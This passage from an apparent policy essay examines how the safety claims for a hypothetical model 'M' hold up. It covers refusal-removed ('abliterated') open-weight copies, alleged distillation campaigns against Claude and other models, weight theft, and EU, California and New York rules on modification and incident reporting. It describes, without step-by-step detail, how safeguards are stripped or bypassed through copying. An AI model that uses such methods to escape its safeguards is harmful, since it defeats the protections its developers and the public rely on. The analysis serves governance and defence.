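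Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who made the Heretic tool, told Transformer that most of the demand for altered models comes from research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, said that unrestricted models help professionals look for weaknesses, but he also saw clear risks in giving the models away. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thought the risks outweighed the benefits because nobody can control a model after its release.

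There is good evidence that safeguards can get in a defender's way. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the filters on advanced closed models misclassified its analysis as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. That supports having open-weight models available to defenders. It is weaker support for publishing models with every safeguard removed, because a developer could give verified defenders a less guarded version through a hosted service. Weidmann may be right about who wants altered models, but he has no reliable way to know, because people can download them without stating a purpose.

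None of these models came from a theft, and their developers mostly expected people to alter them. M's developer can still get an idea from them of what would follow a leak. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard tests AI systems for weaknesses, told CBS News that "every open-weight model has an abliterated version of it". That is probably too sweeping for obscure models, but a leaked frontier model would attract far more interest than most, and many people already have the tools and experience to alter it.

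### Copying through outputs

Distillation is often legitimate, since developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute concerns companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of service.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional rules as well as its terms.

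| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, programming, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming and use of tools |

Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from technical records, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same activity on their own services. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model in the meantime, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

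These are accusations by a competitor, and the post summarises the evidence without reproducing the records. Anthropic also used them to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. Lichtenberg (2026), covering the story for Fortune, placed it in a long debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Still, Anthropic gave specific numbers and publicly named its rivals, which would be a strange risk to take with little evidence.

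The US government has since made similar accusations. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on a White House memo warning of large distillation campaigns. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also listed which models each company had targeted.

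The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, in a passage that CyberScoop quotes. The volumes alone can't establish that. O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion tokens for each of their small models, so a few billion tokens would be a small part of a frontier model's total training text. But they could be a large part of its later training, which shapes how a model reasons and uses tools. At that stage, a small amount of data can change a model's behaviour considerably.

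In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University made Alpaca, one of the first such copies, for less than $600 by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model. (Qi and colleagues later used these examples.) In a preliminary, informal comparison, Alpaca followed instructions about as well as the OpenAI model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million, but nearly three times the number of Alpaca examples. Copying an assistant's style is much easier than copying a frontier model's abilities, though, so Alpaca's price is a poor guide to what MiniMax gained.

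### Do safeguards carry over to a distilled model?

Anthropic writes that models made by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, but it does not report testing any such model. Surrounding safeguards stay with the host, so no test is needed to show that distillation does not copy them. The Stanford researchers had to add their own filter to the public demonstration of Alpaca, using OpenAI's moderation tool, and warned that it would not cover copies run elsewhere.

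It is less clear whether a copied model inherits refusals. If the collected answers include refusals, the new model may learn to refuse as well. A company that wants a capable model has a reason to remove those examples, but it can also add its own safety training. The activity that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek included requests for inoffensive answers about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach DeepSeek's models to avoid such subjects. The copier apparently wanted restrictions, but different ones from Anthropic's. The April memo, as quoted by Axios, also contains a warning about lost guardrails, but it refers to those meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which have little to do with weapons.

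The British and American institutes found weak safeguards in Kimi K3, which fits Anthropic's prediction, since K3's maker, Moonshot, is one of the companies accused of copying. But weak safeguards are also common in models whose makers nobody has accused of copying, and the finding doesn't show where K3's abilities came from. A proper test would distil one model into another under controlled conditions, then give both the same harmful requests with the filters off.

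Filters on the original model may limit what a copier can collect. If M's filters block every answer about task X, the copier's data will contain no such answers, and the new model will have to get that knowledge elsewhere. A thief who takes the weights gets whatever M knows about X, including what the filters would have blocked. Distillation is therefore probably less serious than theft for dangers that depend on specific facts, as many biological dangers do.

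Hacking, by contrast, depends heavily on the general skill that gpt-oss lacked in Wallace and colleagues' tests. All three campaigns that Anthropic described targeted reasoning, programming or tool use. Each request would have looked like ordinary work, so a filter for hacking would probably not have blocked it, even though the skills would be useful in a later attack.

Distillation can also pass a model's abilities to the altered models on Hugging Face. The agencies named Moonshot and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, and both companies publish the weights of their leading models. If outputs from American models improved GLM-5.3, then copies of it with their refusals removed now have some of the ability it gained, although the American developers never lost their weights. How much of its ability came from those outputs is unknown. If M were distilled in the same way, clause 2 would exclude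 the distilled models and their altered copies, so none of them could refute the claim.

### What never reaches the record

The public record contains few failed attempts because developers seldom announce that they have stopped an intruder. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the leading developers withstood five serious attempts on their weights in 2026 or five hundred. The absence of confirmed thefts would be reassuring if there had been five hundred attempts, but nearly meaningless if there had been five. Anthropic's figure of 24,000 accounts also includes only those it found, so it would omit a more careful distiller who sent fewer or more varied requests.

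Harm is even harder to trace. There is no public case in which somebody clearly used one of the leaked, distilled or altered models described here to cause the kind of mass harm that M's claim is about. That could mean that such harm is rare, or that investigators cannot tell which model an attacker used. Some other harm is clear. The intrusion at Fireworks exposed the driving licence details of thousands of Uber drivers, according to TechRadar, and stolen accounts have cost companies a great deal of money. But these are ordinary harms from a data breach, and would have been much the same if no model had been involved.

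The record is also lopsided because misuse is easier to detect on hosted models than on private copies. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts. It was able to do so partly because the conversations ran on a system it oversees, as CBS News points out. If the same people had run an altered model on their own computers, there would have been no account to ban and probably no report. A count of reported misuse would therefore find more on hosted services than on stolen or altered copies, but this wouldn't show that the copies were safer.

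## What the law requires when a model is modified or its weights are taken

In clause 11 of M's statement, the developer promised to withdraw its safety claim within a day of learning that a condition had failed. No law in the European Union, California or New York requires such a promise, but all three regulate the largest models. Their rules differ on whether a developer must state a model's intended use and conditions, who must reassess the model after somebody modifies it, and what the developer must report if somebody takes the weights.

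### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (European Commission, 2025), but different parts apply from different dates. The Act has one set of rules for "high-risk" systems, which do sensitive tasks such as sorting job applicants, and another for general-purpose models such as M.

The high-risk rules come closest to requiring an applicability statement. The provider, normally the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must specify the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. It must also assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that is likely given how people ordinarily behave. So a provider can't avoid responsibility for predictable misuse just by defining the purpose narrowly.

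Another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the bank that fine-tuned M for customer support starts using it to judge whether people are creditworthy, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The bank then has to assess and document the system as its provider, even if it changes none of the weights. M's developer would normally have to provide information to help, but a statement of scope removes that duty if it clearly specifies that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one.

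Theft of the weights counts as a serious incident under these rules only if it leads to a consequence such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

In July 2026, an amending law postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### The one-third test for general-purpose models

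The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must document a model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, and give information to companies that build on it. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from much of this unless they pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

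If somebody else modifies the model, the Commission's guidelines determine who has to meet these duties. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

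The bank's first project, the support chat, shows how high this threshold is. Suppose that M has one trillion parameters and that the developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens. A common estimate of the operations needed is 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives

6 × 10¹² × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁶.

A third of that is 6 × 10²⁵. If the bank trains M three times over on 5,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each, it uses 15 million tokens, and

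6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10⁷) = 9 × 10¹⁹.

The bank would have to do about 670,000 times as much training to become the provider. It may not know how much computing power M's developer used, since many developers keep this secret. According to Freshfields, a modifier that can't estimate the figure should use a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The bank would still have to do about 37,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

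Attempts to undo safeguards also fall far below it. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge they had filtered out of their models, they used about 0.05% as much training as the models had originally received.

The European Commission deliberately set the threshold high. Its *General FAQ* explains that not every modification should create a new model, and that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. This is sensible for a company that teaches a model its product names. But, like the chip records Gomes proposed, a threshold based on computing power will miss modifications that remove a model's refusals.

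The underlying test could be read more strictly, since removing M's refusals could significantly change its systemic risk even if doing so took very little computing power. The FAQ makes that reading harder to defend, because it ties the change of provider specifically to the one-third threshold.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only the additional data and computing power, but if the model has systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission.

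The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider. Any later training by the provider or on its behalf counts as part of the same model, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. M's developer therefore stays responsible for M however much it retrains the model. It is less clear how this applies to the bank's version, which the developer trains on its own computers but at the bank's request.

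### The Code of Practice

A provider can follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, to show that it meets the general-purpose duties. The Code's provisions for models with systemic risk include several things that M's statement contained.

The developer must set a security goal that names the kinds of attacker it plans to stop, including insiders. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. M's clause 10 served a similar purpose but was public, whereas the Code requires a developer to publish at most a summary.

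The developer must update the report if it has grounds to believe that the report's reasoning no longer holds, for example because further training has changed what the model can do. It must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. A shorter process is enough if the developer has already assessed one model in full and a new model is similarly safe or safer. A claim can therefore carry over to a derivative model if the developer justifies this by comparing the two models.

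If somebody copies the weights out of the company, the Code treats this as a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer must make a first report within five days of learning of it, even if nobody was hurt. The Code's security requirements do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. When they release a model, they must publish its intended uses and any general restrictions or conditions on its use. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers can include all of this in a system card.

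The law thus requires developers to disclose much of the information needed to state a deployment scope, but not to connect it. M's developer could list the model's conditions of use on one page and its test results on another without explaining which results depend on which conditions. In its analysis, the California State Assembly described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

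The ban on misleading statements may do more to keep a safety claim accurate. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If M's developer learned that M's weights had been stolen but kept telling customers that nobody could use M without its filters, it would have trouble defending that statement as reasonable. It is less clear whether the developer would also have to correct an old system card that was still online. Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which apply only to the larger developers and are capped at $1 million per violation.

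The law also sets its own baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer in California therefore can't argue that its model is harmless just because a rival's model gives the same instructions. M's baseline does include other AI models.

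A developer must publish a new report before it releases "a substantially modified version" of a frontier model. It decides for itself what counts as substantial, though the larger developers must publish how they decide. The bank has no such duty because it has itself used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. M's developer might have to report on the bank's version, since it makes that version available to somebody else, but only if it considers the fine-tuning a substantial modification.

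The rule on theft is much weaker than the one in the EU's Code. Unauthorised access to the weights, or copying them, is a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer then has 15 days after discovering the incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a spy copied M's weights and nobody was killed or injured as a result, the developer would not have to report it as a weights incident.

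The law protects employees who manage these risks if they tell the Attorney General about activities by the developer that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. The public might hear very little either way, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year from 2027.

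### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now largely follows California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the same thresholds as California's law, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, developers must publish a model's intended uses and restrictions and report again on a substantially modified version.

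The deadline for incidents is shorter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) puts it at 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. A developer can't wait for a long investigation to finish before reporting. But New York's definition of an incident closely follows California's, so it probably also excludes a theft that has hurt nobody.

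The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 went further. According to the National Law Review, it would have required developers to report the theft, accidental release or escape of a model's weights if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. An early text from the New York State Senate also required developers to describe how they tested whether people could dangerously modify a model or use it to create another one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says the bill covered some distilled models if the developer had spent at least $5 million on distillation.

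New York has since replaced that version. A narrower definition spares the state reports about incidents that cause no harm, but a report of stolen weights is most useful before anyone is hurt, while others still have time to prepare.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version, she wrote in a memo that a report about a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. That is fair to the developer, which may know almost nothing about the modified model.

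### What happens to M under these rules

The table applies the rules to M, assuming that its developer follows the Code and earns more than $500 million a year.

| Event | European Union | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer releases M | It documents the intended tasks and explains to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable | It publishes intended uses, conditions and a summary of its risk assessments | Much the same as California |
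| The bank fine-tunes M for customer support | The bank does not become M's provider | The bank has no duty; the developer reports if it considers the change substantial | Much the same as California |
| A spy copies the weights and nobody is hurt | The developer reports within five days of becoming aware | No incident report | Probably no incident report |
| Someone dies as a result of the theft | The developer reports, with a deadline that depends on the harm | The developer reports within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if more danger is imminent | The developer reports within 72 hours, or 24 if more danger is imminent |
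| A stranger removes the refusals from a stolen copy | The stranger is far below the one-third threshold | The stranger is not a frontier developer | The stranger is not a frontier developer |

The last row is the most worrying because the person who has made M more dangerous has no duty to reassess it and would probably ignore such a duty. The duty to report a theft has the same weakness as clause 11, since it begins only when the developer discovers the theft.

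The American laws also put the duty to report on the company that trained the model. A company like Fireworks, which hosts other companies' fine-tuned models, may not have trained a frontier model itself, so these laws might not require it to report the theft of the weights of the bank's version. The bank's contract with such a host would therefore need its own deadline for reporting a theft.

Most open-weight models fall outside the American laws, because few models of any kind have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It may be hard to decide who is responsible if somebody modifies one and causes harm with it. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries.

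### Proposals for derivative models

Two proposals from 2026 would assign duties to the people who modify and host models, regardless of how much computing power they use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "safety card" to accompany open-weight models. Tse and colleagues propose a broader framework for deciding whether to release a model's weights and who should manage the risks afterwards.

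Chae and colleagues first examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, and 376 had what the researchers counted as safety-specific fields. That count is probably too high, because the researchers searched the cards for keywords. Their keywords for chemical, biological and nuclear risks include any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentioned a model's programming capabilities would match. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

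The template would give readers more information about scope than most existing cards do. Developers would list intended and out-of-scope uses, the models whose outputs shaped the new one, and the least effort needed to bypass the safeguards. A standard notice limits the stated safety properties to "this specific release and checkpoint", with a warning that they don't automatically transfer to derivatives. M's clause 2 had a similar limit, but the template also includes instructions on handling that limit for whoever modifies the model next.

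| Who | Safety card (Chae and colleagues) | Open-weight framework (Tse and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Describe the model's origins, safety training, tests and known failures | Test the most dangerous version that others could make, and restrict or postpone release if the risk is too high |
| Modifier | Retest safety, at least with spot checks, and update or replace the card | Set up its own risk management, suited to its role |
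| Hosting platform | Store the card in machine-readable form, and remove or restrict models repeatedly linked to misuse | Check users' identities and monitor use, since the developer no longer can |

The proposals disagree about who has to make the claim for a derivative model. Under the safety card, whoever modifies the model makes a new claim. Under the framework, the original developer has to account for derivatives before they exist, because it should publish weights without restrictions only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the released model and for versions that others might maliciously retrain.

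For a danger like task X, the framework's approach is better because it doesn't rely on the cooperation of the person most likely to do harm. The safety card is more useful for modifiers who mean well. The bank, for example, could use the card's list of tests even though Chae and colleagues did not design the template for hosted models.

Under Tse and colleagues' framework, whether a risk is unacceptable depends on an overall judgement of the model, its likely users and society's ability to cope, so two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. One of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, makes the GLM models and has a commercial interest in which risks count as unacceptable.

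Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of careful release. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staged release gave testers time to examine the original model, but it couldn't prevent the altered versions that later appeared on Hugging Face.

### Cost and enforcement

One objection to documentation rules is that they create work without changing what anyone does. Chae and colleagues acknowledge research showing that compulsory disclosures, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, often fail to inform people and can put small businesses at a disadvantage. They reply that safety cards would have technically skilled readers, and that weak voluntary rules might lead governments to impose stricter ones.

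The reply works better for people who read the completed template than for people who have to fill it in. The template has eight numbered sections after its introduction and dozens of boxes to tick. A large company could complete it easily, but a hobbyist who merges two models over a weekend would be tempted to copy the old answers. Requiring three facts from everyone would be more realistic: which model they started with, what they changed, and whether they retested its safety.

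Enforcement is harder because uploaders can be anonymous or live in another country, and Tse and colleagues concede that, with some effort, people can defeat the methods for tracing a derivative to its original model. Chae and colleagues therefore want platforms to do much of the enforcement, for instance by making users acknowledge the safety information before a download. They also suggest comparing misuse between well-documented and poorly documented models, which would be worthwhile because nobody has yet shown that better documentation reduces misuse.

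Even full disclosure would solve only part of the problem. An uploader who labels a model "abliterated" has already disclosed the most important change. That label warns businesses that want a safe model, but it also helps people find an unsafe one.

### Licence terms

A developer can also forbid harmful uses in the model's licence. Meta's Llama licence does this through an acceptable use policy, and a user who breaks the policy can lose the right to use the model. Most of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined have no such policy. About 61% use permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let people use and modify a model for almost any purpose.

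A separate usage policy may not bind people who receive a model under a permissive licence. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models but mostly releases them under Apache 2.0, and its model cards don't mention the policy. American courts have often refused to enforce terms that users had no real notice of. Copyright also may not protect model weights, since an automated process produces them and copyright requires a human author. If it doesn't, a licence based on copyright may give the developer little to enforce.

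Tse and colleagues report that derivatives re-uploaded to hosting platforms don't reliably keep the original model's use restrictions. A developer that noticed a missing restriction would still have to identify the uploader and go to court, and other people could make more copies in the meantime. Someone who stole M's weights would never have agreed to a licence. The developer could sue for the theft, but that wouldn't bring the weights back under its control.

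Chae and colleagues have drafted a version of Apache 2.0 that includes a use policy and lets the developer terminate the licence for a serious breach. The existing licence already requires people to mark the files they have changed. The draft's most practical change, though a smaller one, would move that notice to the model card, where a company choosing a model is much more likely to see it.
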